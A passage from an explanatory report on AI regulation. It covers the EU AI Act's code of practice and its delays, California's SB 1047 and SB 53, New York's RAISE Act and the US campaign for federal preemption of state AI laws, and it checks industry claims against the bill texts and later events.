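OpenAI and Mistral both stayed in Europe. Altman said in February 2025 that OpenAI would comply with the Act, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, and that week the company began letting European business customers keep their data in Europe. In 2026 it was supplying advanced models to European cybersecurity agencies. In April 2026, TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* reported that Mistral had just presented Brussels with a 22-point plan to speed up European AI.

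Some products did not reach Europe on time. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the rules there were unpredictable. Its main difficulty was with data-protection law, not the AI Act.

The threatened departures did not happen, but the executives were writing about a stricter draft that never became law, so this is not a clean test of their prediction. The loss of sovereignty is even harder to attribute to the Act. Europe's best models still trailed those of the United States and China in 2026, but the executives had written in their letter of Europe's chance to "rejoin" the leaders, which implies that it was already behind. The Act's duties for general-purpose models also did not apply until August 2025. At most, the prospect of the law might have discouraged investors before then.

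### The code of practice and "stop the clock"

The Act only outlines the duties of developers of general-purpose AI models, and the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice with the details. A developer can sign the code to show that it complies with the Act, or refuse and show compliance another way.

The experts' first draft of the code, in November 2024, required developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made assessing discrimination optional. Under the final code, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had called the draft requirements unworkable and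 technically unfeasible. Campaign groups objected that the drafters had held separate workshops for the developers.

On 3 July 2025, a week before the code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for European companies to compete, and pointed out that companies still lacked the guidance they needed to comply. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause.

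Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha signed the code that summer. Mistral also signed, within weeks of asking for a two-year delay, which suggests that it could accept the duties for general-purpose models. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code might slow European AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

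### The Digital Omnibus

Four months after ruling out a pause, the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues. The changes took effect on 27 July, as Cooley reported, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
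|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, exams and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | none | December 2026 |

The companies had asked for a two-year delay on everything. They got 16 months for most high-risk uses, a year for products and no delay for general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

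Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the official reason for the delay was to give companies technical standards before they had to meet the requirements. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for high-risk AI only in October 2026. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply in August 2026, before any of these standards were published.

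The claim that standards were missing was the best supported in the campaign, since anyone could check it. It justified a narrower delay than the companies had requested, because developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow. It also leaves out the risk of delay, which is that people whom software turns down for a job or a loan go another 16 months without the protections the Act had promised them.

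Critics attacked the Omnibus from opposite directions. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, cite the Commission president's open call for deregulation in October 2025 as an example of political leaders preparing to undermine existing rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On that view, companies will face nearly the same burden in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026.

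## What was said about California's SB 1047 and what the bill required

Opponents of California's SB 1047 made specific claims about who it would hurt, which can be checked against the bill's text. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate the next day. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

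### The final text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and more than $100 million worth of computing power. The bill also covered fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data), but only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on a covered model and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would update the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

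SB 1047 required developers to take several steps before training a covered model. They had to protect it against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol explaining how they would test for dangerous abilities and what they would do about them. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and protect whistleblowers. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill did not require a licence or set a waiting period.

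A "critical harm" was one of four things:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

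The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

The attorney general could seek a penalty if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the threshold. The attorney general could also sue for damages or ask a court to order a developer to comply, but the bill contained no criminal penalties.

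Earlier versions of the bill were harsher. Pluribus News reported that the August amendments removed criminal penalties for perjury and limited civil penalties to cases of harm or a threat to public safety. Legislators also dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave some of its powers to an existing agency. They replaced the July draft's requirement of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a requirement that developers take "reasonable care", and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Some of the best-known objections to the bill were therefore out of date by the time it reached Newsom.

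### The opponents' claims

Meta wrote to legislators that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google wrote to them that it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups. Wiener (2024) answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July, and Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied at length on 2 August.

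Four days later the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) attacked the bill in Fortune, predicting a "death knell" for academic AI in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill*. OpenAI (2024) objected on 21 August in a letter from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, Google's AI research team, argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology, much as Mistral's chief executive had argued in Europe.

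| Claim | Final text | Wiener's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse (Y Combinator) | Civil penalties only | Perjury requires a deliberate lie | False |
| Developers would face criminal liability in some cases (Andreessen Horowitz) | Civil penalties only | Only people who lied to the government would | True of an earlier draft |
| Start-ups would bear the burden (Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, Li) | Minimum of $100 million for training, $10 million for fine-tuning | Only large laboratories qualify | False for nearly all start-ups |
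| A "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI (Li) | Shutdown applies only to models the developer controls | He never meant it to reach further | False; arguable of an earlier draft |
| Developers of open models would face unrealistic duties (Meta) | Reasonable care extends to some modified copies | The bill protects open source | Arguable |
| Developers would have to meet standards that do not exist (Meta) | Developers must "consider" official guidance and best practice | Critics should suggest clearer wording | Arguable |
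| The bill regulates technology instead of uses (Ng) | Size and cost decide which models it covers | The threshold spares models without dangerous abilities | Arguable |
| Talent and companies would leave (OpenAI, Y Combinator) | Definition of "developer" mentions no location | It applies to anyone doing business in California | Untestable |
| National security would suffer (OpenAI) | State enforces, but federal law prevails | OpenAI does not criticise any provision | Untestable |

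Y Combinator wrote that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", in a letter excerpted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024). The claim came from the statement of compliance, which the bill originally required company officers to sign under penalty of perjury. But perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest mistake about a model's dangers would not have counted.

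Andreessen Horowitz made a better version of this argument. It said that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the statements useless. The firm cited a study of financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions when companies disclosed too much. The study supports the argument only by analogy, but most opponents offered less. The argument partly applied even after the August amendments, because officers still had to sign the statements.

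### Start-ups

Andreessen Horowitz wrote that early-stage AI start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. As evidence, it cited the many such start-ups, including several it had funded, that had raised more than that from investors. The amount a company raises is not the amount it spends on computing power for one model, though a few very well-funded start-ups might have met the bill's threshold.

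The firm was right that the July draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. But it also claimed that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4 already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. Those companies had used that much computing power to train the models from scratch, and the threshold for that was more than three times higher. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached that higher threshold.

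The firm also predicted that the bill's computing threshold would soon cover small companies, just as old export controls on supercomputers would cover today's smartphones. The bill's minimum training cost of $100 million would have prevented this. If the price of computing power halved, a model that had cost $100 million to train would cost $50 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. More companies would have come under the bill only if more of them spent over $100 million on a model. That was quite likely as budgets grew, but such companies could afford legal advice.

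Li worried about "budding coders" and universities, but acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold. She feared that universities would cross it if governments gave them much more money for AI. That would be a reason to exempt universities, but it does not show that the bill would have hurt academic research as it stood.

### Open models and liability

Li feared that developers would hesitate to build on open models that someone else could shut down. Wiener replied that the shutdown rule had never applied to copies outside the original developer's control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". The amendment had not made it clear, because the July draft made this exception only for modified copies and other derivatives, as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out. The final text extended the exception to original models.

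The firm also compared a kill switch to a back door that hackers could exploit, which would make the bill's safety measure a new danger. But the bill did not require anyone to build a switch into the model, and a company can shut down a model it runs by turning off its own computers.

Liability was a more serious problem for open models. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that if the original developer could be liable for someone else's misuse, "the natural response" would be to stop releasing open models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Since users can remove an open model's safeguards, a company whose model could help someone build a biological weapon might not have been able to release it openly while taking reasonable care. Supporters would answer that the bill was meant to prevent such releases. No open model of 2024 was large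 enough to be covered, so the claim that the bill would end open AI was a prediction about what companies would do with much larger models.

Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported Wiener's argument that the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning and the limit on shutdowns reflected the concerns of open-source developers. But the final definition of a modified copy was still imperfect. It included copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Read literally, it left out a copy fine-tuned for $50,000, which legislators can hardly have intended.

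Some opponents continued to exaggerate the developer's liability after the amendments. In September CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, compared the bill to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever misuse their engines and holding them "automatically liable" for any harm. The final text required developers to take reasonable care, and the attorney general had to show a violation. After the bill failed, a 2025 interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, still described SB 1047 as making companies liable for "any harms" their models caused.

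Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was unnecessary because making biological weapons and attacking computer networks were already crimes. Those laws punish the attacker, while SB 1047 concerned a developer that carelessly helps one. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help. How reliably it can do so is disputed, so Meta had some reason to object to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Anthropic agreed that best practice in AI safety was still a matter for original research.

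### Leaving California

OpenAI predicted that the bill would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Companies would have reason to leave over the bill only if complying cost more than moving and moving exempted them from the law. Wiener replied that the law would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. He called the threat to leave a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024).

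Andreessen Horowitz objected that the July draft did not mention doing business in California, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. The final definition of "developer" did not mention doing business in the state either, so a court might have had to decide whether the bill covered companies outside California. But the definition had no exemption for companies based elsewhere, as Y Combinator had claimed.

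To support its prediction, the firm noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023 and that Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas. These examples show that companies and jobs do leave California, but not that a safety law for the largest AI models would drive them out. The firm also noted that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products from Europe. Its source on Apple blamed the EU's "big tech law", and Meta's main difficulty was with data protection, so neither case was good evidence about an AI safety law.

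### National security

Kwon argued that federal agencies with the right expertise should handle threats such as biological weapons. If states competed with the federal government for scarce specialists, he wrote, the country would be less protected against those threats. He also thought federal rules would help the United States stay ahead of China. Andreessen Horowitz also warned that Chinese companies were catching up and called it "the worst time" for new burdens.

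Neither letter estimated how many specialists California would hire or how far the bill would set American companies back. The bill told developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, and it did not apply where federal law overrode it. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision". That was nearly right, since Kwon objected to the state enforcing safety protocols and to its new board, but not to any duty the bill placed on OpenAI.

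The growing number of opponents made the case against the bill look stronger than it was. *Lies and deception*, a critique of Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, points out that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, relied partly on Li and on other members of Congress when she opposed SB 1047. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and her colleagues.

### The supporters' claims

Some of Wiener's statements were also wrong. In July he told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. That same month, Anthropic wrote that the state could seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". Even under the final text, the attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt, and could seek a penalty for harm far short of a catastrophe.

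Wiener was right that the bill required no licence. His claim that it did not apply to start-ups was true of nearly all of them, but whether the bill applied depended on a model's cost, not the company's age or size. He also said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by his office, that the bill put into law what the largest companies had already promised. Those companies had promised to test their models for safety, but not to hire auditors each year to check their compliance with a state law or to report incidents to the state within 72 hours.

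Wiener also wrote that predictions of an exodus from California never come true. California's technology industry did survive the state's privacy law, but his claim is too strong for individual companies, since Tesla did move.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, said in the press release, "We will be safer with SB 1047". Like OpenAI's prediction of an exodus, this was an assertion, and the veto made both untestable. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, called the bill a "positive and reasonable step" for both safety and innovation (Bengio, 2024). Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, also backed it. Their expertise is good reason to take the risk the bill targeted seriously, but it does not establish how much the bill would have reduced that risk.

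### Anthropic, Musk and the veto

Anthropic examined the bill more closely than any other developer. On 23 July it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Its main proposal was to replace enforcement before harm occurred with deterrence. Each company would write and publish its own safety protocol, and the state would punish companies that lied about theirs. If a catastrophe followed and the protocol had fallen short of best practice, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic warned that regulators might be wrong about which precautions work, and so burden developers without making anyone safer. As evidence, it cited the many ambiguities it found when it first applied its own safety policy to a product launch.

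Legislators adopted some of the proposals. They dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, the perjury provision and a section on uniform prices for computing power. They kept the checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It expected the burden on companies like itself to be manageable and thought serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years. It agreed with OpenAI that the federal government was in theory better placed to handle national security threats, but doubted that Congress would act in time. In the letter, Amodei set out the benefits and drawbacks of particular clauses, and Anthropic's view of the bill had changed when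 the clauses did. The letter is the clearest example in this dispute of weighing the risk a restriction targets against the restriction's side effects, although it gave no numbers for either.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also building very large models, wrote on 26 August that California should "probably" pass the bill. He said it was a tough call and that he had long favoured regulating AI like any other technology that could endanger the public.

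In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not repeat the claims about jail, open models or an exodus. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a law for California alone "may well be warranted". He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it for something risky.

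Newsom's argument about false security is a risk-risk argument, and he gave no evidence for it. He feared that the bill would reach too few developers, the opposite of the complaint from Andreessen Horowitz and Li that it would reach too many.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to advise him on regulating AI. Wiener drew on their work for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

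| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue over $500 million | much the same developers as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | yes | yes | yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
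| Whistleblower protection | yes | yes | no |
| Annual outside audit | yes | no | no |
| Duty to be able to shut models down | yes | no | no |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | yes | no | no |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The law Newsom later signed kept SB 1047's duties to publish and report but dropped those that could have stopped a release or exposed a developer to a very large penalty. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for ignoring smaller models, but the new law placed its main duties on an even narrower group of companies. Its deadline for reporting incidents was the one Anthropic had requested in 2024.

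Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. It still preferred federal rules but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply with federal standards instead, and Andreessen Horowitz again suggested that state AI laws might violate the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce, according to the 2025 interview with Wiener. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, although they also wanted Congress to act. By then some in the industry were trying to get Congress to override such state laws, and a super PAC had targeted the act's sponsor, Alex Bores.

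SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Late that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still had their headquarters in California, and the best American models were still about three months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Meta, also based in California, had resumed releasing open models in August. The exodus of companies and the end of open AI models that opponents of SB 1047 had predicted do not seem to have happened.

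It is weak evidence against them, however, because SB 53 left out the liability, audits and limits on release that they had objected to most. It does count against the broader claim that any state safety law would drive AI companies away, though eleven months is a short time and nobody knows what those companies would have done without the law. The law's benefits are also hard to see, since most people would have expected a year without an AI catastrophe in California anyway. New York's law will not add to the evidence until it takes effect in January 2027.

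## The campaign to stop US state AI laws

Congress had passed no general AI law by 2025, so American AI companies mostly had to deal with the states. Fighting one bill at a time, as they had with SB 1047, was slow, and a single act of Congress could override state laws across the country. This is called preemption, and it applies when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters usually argued that a "patchwork" of fifty sets of state rules would burden AI developers, especially start-ups, and so weaken the United States against China.

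That argument combines a claim about cost with a claim about security, and the two mostly concern different companies. A ten-person start-up may struggle to pay for legal advice in a dozen states, but its troubles would hardly decide a race with China. The companies that might decide it, such as OpenAI or Google, can afford the lawyers. Connecting the two claims requires evidence that state laws slow the leading developers, or the businesses that use AI, enough for China to benefit.

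### OpenAI and Google ask for preemption

On 13 March 2025 both companies answered a White House request for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) proposed that developers cooperate with the federal government on a "purely voluntary" basis, keeping it informed about risks and new abilities, and that the government test models at its own secure sites. In return, companies would get relief from the "781 and counting" AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year.

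OpenAI cited a TechCrunch news story for its figure of 781 bills. The figure counts bills on any aspect of AI, most of which were bound to fail, and it doesn't measure the cost of compliance. When OpenAI described the relief in detail, it asked more narrowly for protection from state rules on "frontier model security". No state had such a law at the time, and OpenAI's only example was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier.

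OpenAI also listed state laws among China's "strategic advantages". It argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so the burden would fall on American companies. This is plausible, but a Chinese rival gains only as much as the American company loses by complying. OpenAI did not estimate that loss or cite any source for the claim.

Google made the same request in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), asking Congress to override state laws on frontier models and prevent a "chaotic patchwork" that would slow AI down. Google footnoted its figures on data-centre power and on errors at the patent office, but it gave no figure or source for the patchwork. It also wrote that governments should intervene in AI applications "only where demonstrably necessary", but it did not apply this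 test to its own request. Unlike OpenAI, it asked for a national framework for frontier models to replace the state laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The vote is poor evidence of what members thought about AI, because they were voting on the whole budget. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there and would have voted against the bill if she had.

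Start-ups and venture-capital investors wrote to Congress in support of the moratorium, citing mainly the burden on young companies. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and about 260 state legislators from all fifty states wrote to oppose it. They objected to losing protections that states had passed while Congress did nothing.

Amodei also opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" for such a fast-changing technology in a *New York Times* essay that June. He proposed a federal rule requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks. He shared some of the worry about a patchwork of state laws and was willing to let the federal rule override them once it existed. Without such a rule, he wrote, the ban would leave states unable to act and the country with no national policy.

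Republican senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to broadband money, and then by cutting it to five years with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. That compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort in the Senate, voted to remove the clause once it was clear that he had lost.

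### A thousand bills and two frontier laws

Supporters of preemption often said that states had introduced more than a thousand AI bills. The count was right. According to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, state legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144.

| Type of law | Enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on deepfakes | 67 |
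| Duties for private companies that develop or use AI | 28 |
| No duties for anyone, such as setting up a study group | 27 |
| Duties for public bodies only | 22 |
| Total | 144 |

About one bill in 43 became a law that imposed requirements on private developers or users of AI. Only two of these 28 laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were safety laws for frontier developers. These developers also run chatbots, so a few of the other 26 laws may also apply to them.

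The total is large partly because MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly, counting bills on self-driving cars and facial recognition as well as budget items meant to attract AI investment. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists the 26 state laws enacted by late November that impose duties on private companies. Eight came from California and the rest from 12 other states. Most applied to a single industry. One requires food-delivery platforms to give customers a way to reach a person, and another forbids Nevada's utilities to let AI make the final decision on cutting off service in an emergency.

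Other counts lead to much the same conclusion. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) tracked 210 bills aimed at industry, while the state legislatures' association tracked 1,033 related to AI in any way. Consumer Federation of America (2025), which opposed preemption, cited Dean Ball, then a White House official, as saying that only a few dozen of the thousand or so bills were substantive regulation.

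The number of bills does measure one burden on companies. They have to track bills before knowing whether they will pass, and laws accumulate from year to year. But supporters of the campaign seldom put a figure on that burden, apart from a model of job losses that the US Chamber of Commerce publicised.

State laws on frontier AI safety hardly conflict. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using "the same core regulatory template". Illinois added a yearly outside audit, and the deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a developer that meets the strictest version of each duty will largely comply with all three laws. Their main duties apply only to large developers, which excludes almost every start-up.

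Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, are closer to the patchwork that companies feared. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 14 such laws enacted in the first half of that year, and legislators disagreed over how strictly companies should have to check users' ages and involve parents. A small company that offers a chatbot to teenagers across the country may well need a lawyer to compare these laws, but it is less clear how the differences between them would help China.

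### The case for one national rule

The best case for federal rules came from Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who works on catastrophic risks from AI, rather than from a company. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he argues that states lack the staff and legal powers to supervise frontier developers properly. In Illinois the developer pays its own auditor, and the law does not expressly let the state write detailed auditing standards, so he expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. He also complains that xAI complied with California's law by publishing a "barebones" safety framework. A federal agency could set minimum standards for both audits and safety frameworks. But his argument supports a national rule stronger than the state laws, which is not what most supporters of the moratorium wanted.

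Opponents of state AI laws also appealed to the US Constitution, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this that, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place burdens on interstate trade that far outweigh the local benefits. Lawyers call this inference the dormant Commerce Clause. The argument has some force for AI because a developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily train another for California, so a large state's rules may govern people who never elected its legislators.

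That is a serious objection to strict state laws, but it does not fit well with the patchwork claim. If developers follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, they have one set of rules instead of fifty. OpenAI came close to accepting this when it endorsed the Illinois bill. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, published by Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups, reports that OpenAI described the bill as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few big states set a standard for the country. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois legislators put the three states' share of the American AI market at roughly 40 per cent.

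Two Supreme Court cases about pork suggest how hard it is to win on the dormant Commerce Clause alone. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which Bullock discusses, the Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because a federal statute overrode it. In 2023, when no federal statute did so, the Court upheld a California ban on pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs. A state frontier law has local benefits to weigh against its burdens, and it treats Californian companies like any others. Opponents could still win in court, but an act of Congress would be a much safer route.

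Critics of preemption usually reply that it may leave nothing in place of the state laws. Bullock says the 2025 moratorium would have replaced them with "essentially nothing". Fraud, product liability and other general laws would still have applied to AI, but they mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and they don't require developers to publish their safety tests or report the theft of a model. OpenAI's voluntary scheme would have left the same gap, because a company could decline to take part.

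### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to pass preemption by attaching it to the annual defence bill, but failed. By then the super PAC Leading the Future was also campaigning for a single national rule. On 11 December President Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025).

Trump summarized the patchwork argument in his order. He wrote that the country was in a race with its adversaries, and that American companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win it. He argued that state-by-state regulation "by definition" created fifty different regimes and made compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". The order contains no evidence for these claims. All fifty states could regulate AI differently, but only two had passed frontier safety laws by the end of that year.

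The order directed federal officials to take several steps:

- The attorney general had to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on it would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- The communications regulator had to consider a national reporting standard that would override state ones.
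- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

None of this cancelled any state law. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its submission that preemption would require an act of Congress, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made the same point when criticizing the order.

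Trump also told his advisers to draft legislation that would leave state child safety laws in place. This was good politics because those laws had strong support in both parties. But the exemption would cover chatbot laws, which differ between states, so small companies may have to comply with many versions.

### Preemption in 2026

The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline for the list. On 24 April, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law Trump had named in the order, and argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the list had still not appeared and that the Justice Department's complaint did not mention effects on interstate trade, the subject of the patchwork argument.

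In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. The federal suit may have contributed, but Colorado's legislators had already delayed the law in 2025 after failing to agree on how to scale it back. The order's effect in other states is hard to see. Brennen counted 109 new AI laws from 29 states by 1 July 2026, down from 121 laws from 39 states by the same date in 2025. He found no clear link between the drop and states' politics or the broadband money they stood to lose.

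Meanwhile the federal government imposed a tougher restriction than any in the state frontier laws. In June, Bullock writes, it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. He thought this showed why Congress should write proper rules in advance. The episode also makes the security half of the patchwork claim harder to defend, because the administration had judged that national security sometimes required withholding a model.

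Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to combine preemption with a federal standard. Their draft that June would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Bullock called its safety rules the best proposed so far at the federal level, but thought the bill would do more harm than good as written. He argued that courts might interpret the ban to cover much more than frontier safety, and that states would be unable to respond to new dangers until 2029.

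Obernolte and Trahan's next version, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that it would bar new state duties only in transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and would impose federal duties in the same areas. Those duties would be heavier than California's, and a developer could face SB 53's maximum penalty for every day a violation continued. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill might appeal to companies that want the same rules everywhere, but differing state laws would be better for those that mainly want fewer rules.

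By late November 2026 Congress had passed no preemption law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FTC had proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws, but no court had endorsed the theory. Democrats were due to take control of the House in January, and Trahan now wanted "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones in force. This would meet Amodei's objection to the moratorium, since a national rule would exist before any state law was overridden. But it would not give companies the uniform rules they had asked for, because any state could still pass stricter laws.

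## What studies show about regulation, compliance costs and innovation

Opponents of the AI Act, SB 1047 and state AI laws warned that regulation would stifle innovation, usually without saying by how much. Economists have tried to measure that effect for older laws, mainly employment and privacy laws, and since 2021 think tanks and trade associations have published figures for AI laws. The economists' studies are more reliable, but the laws they examined differ a good deal from a safety rule for a few very large companies.

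### Measuring innovation

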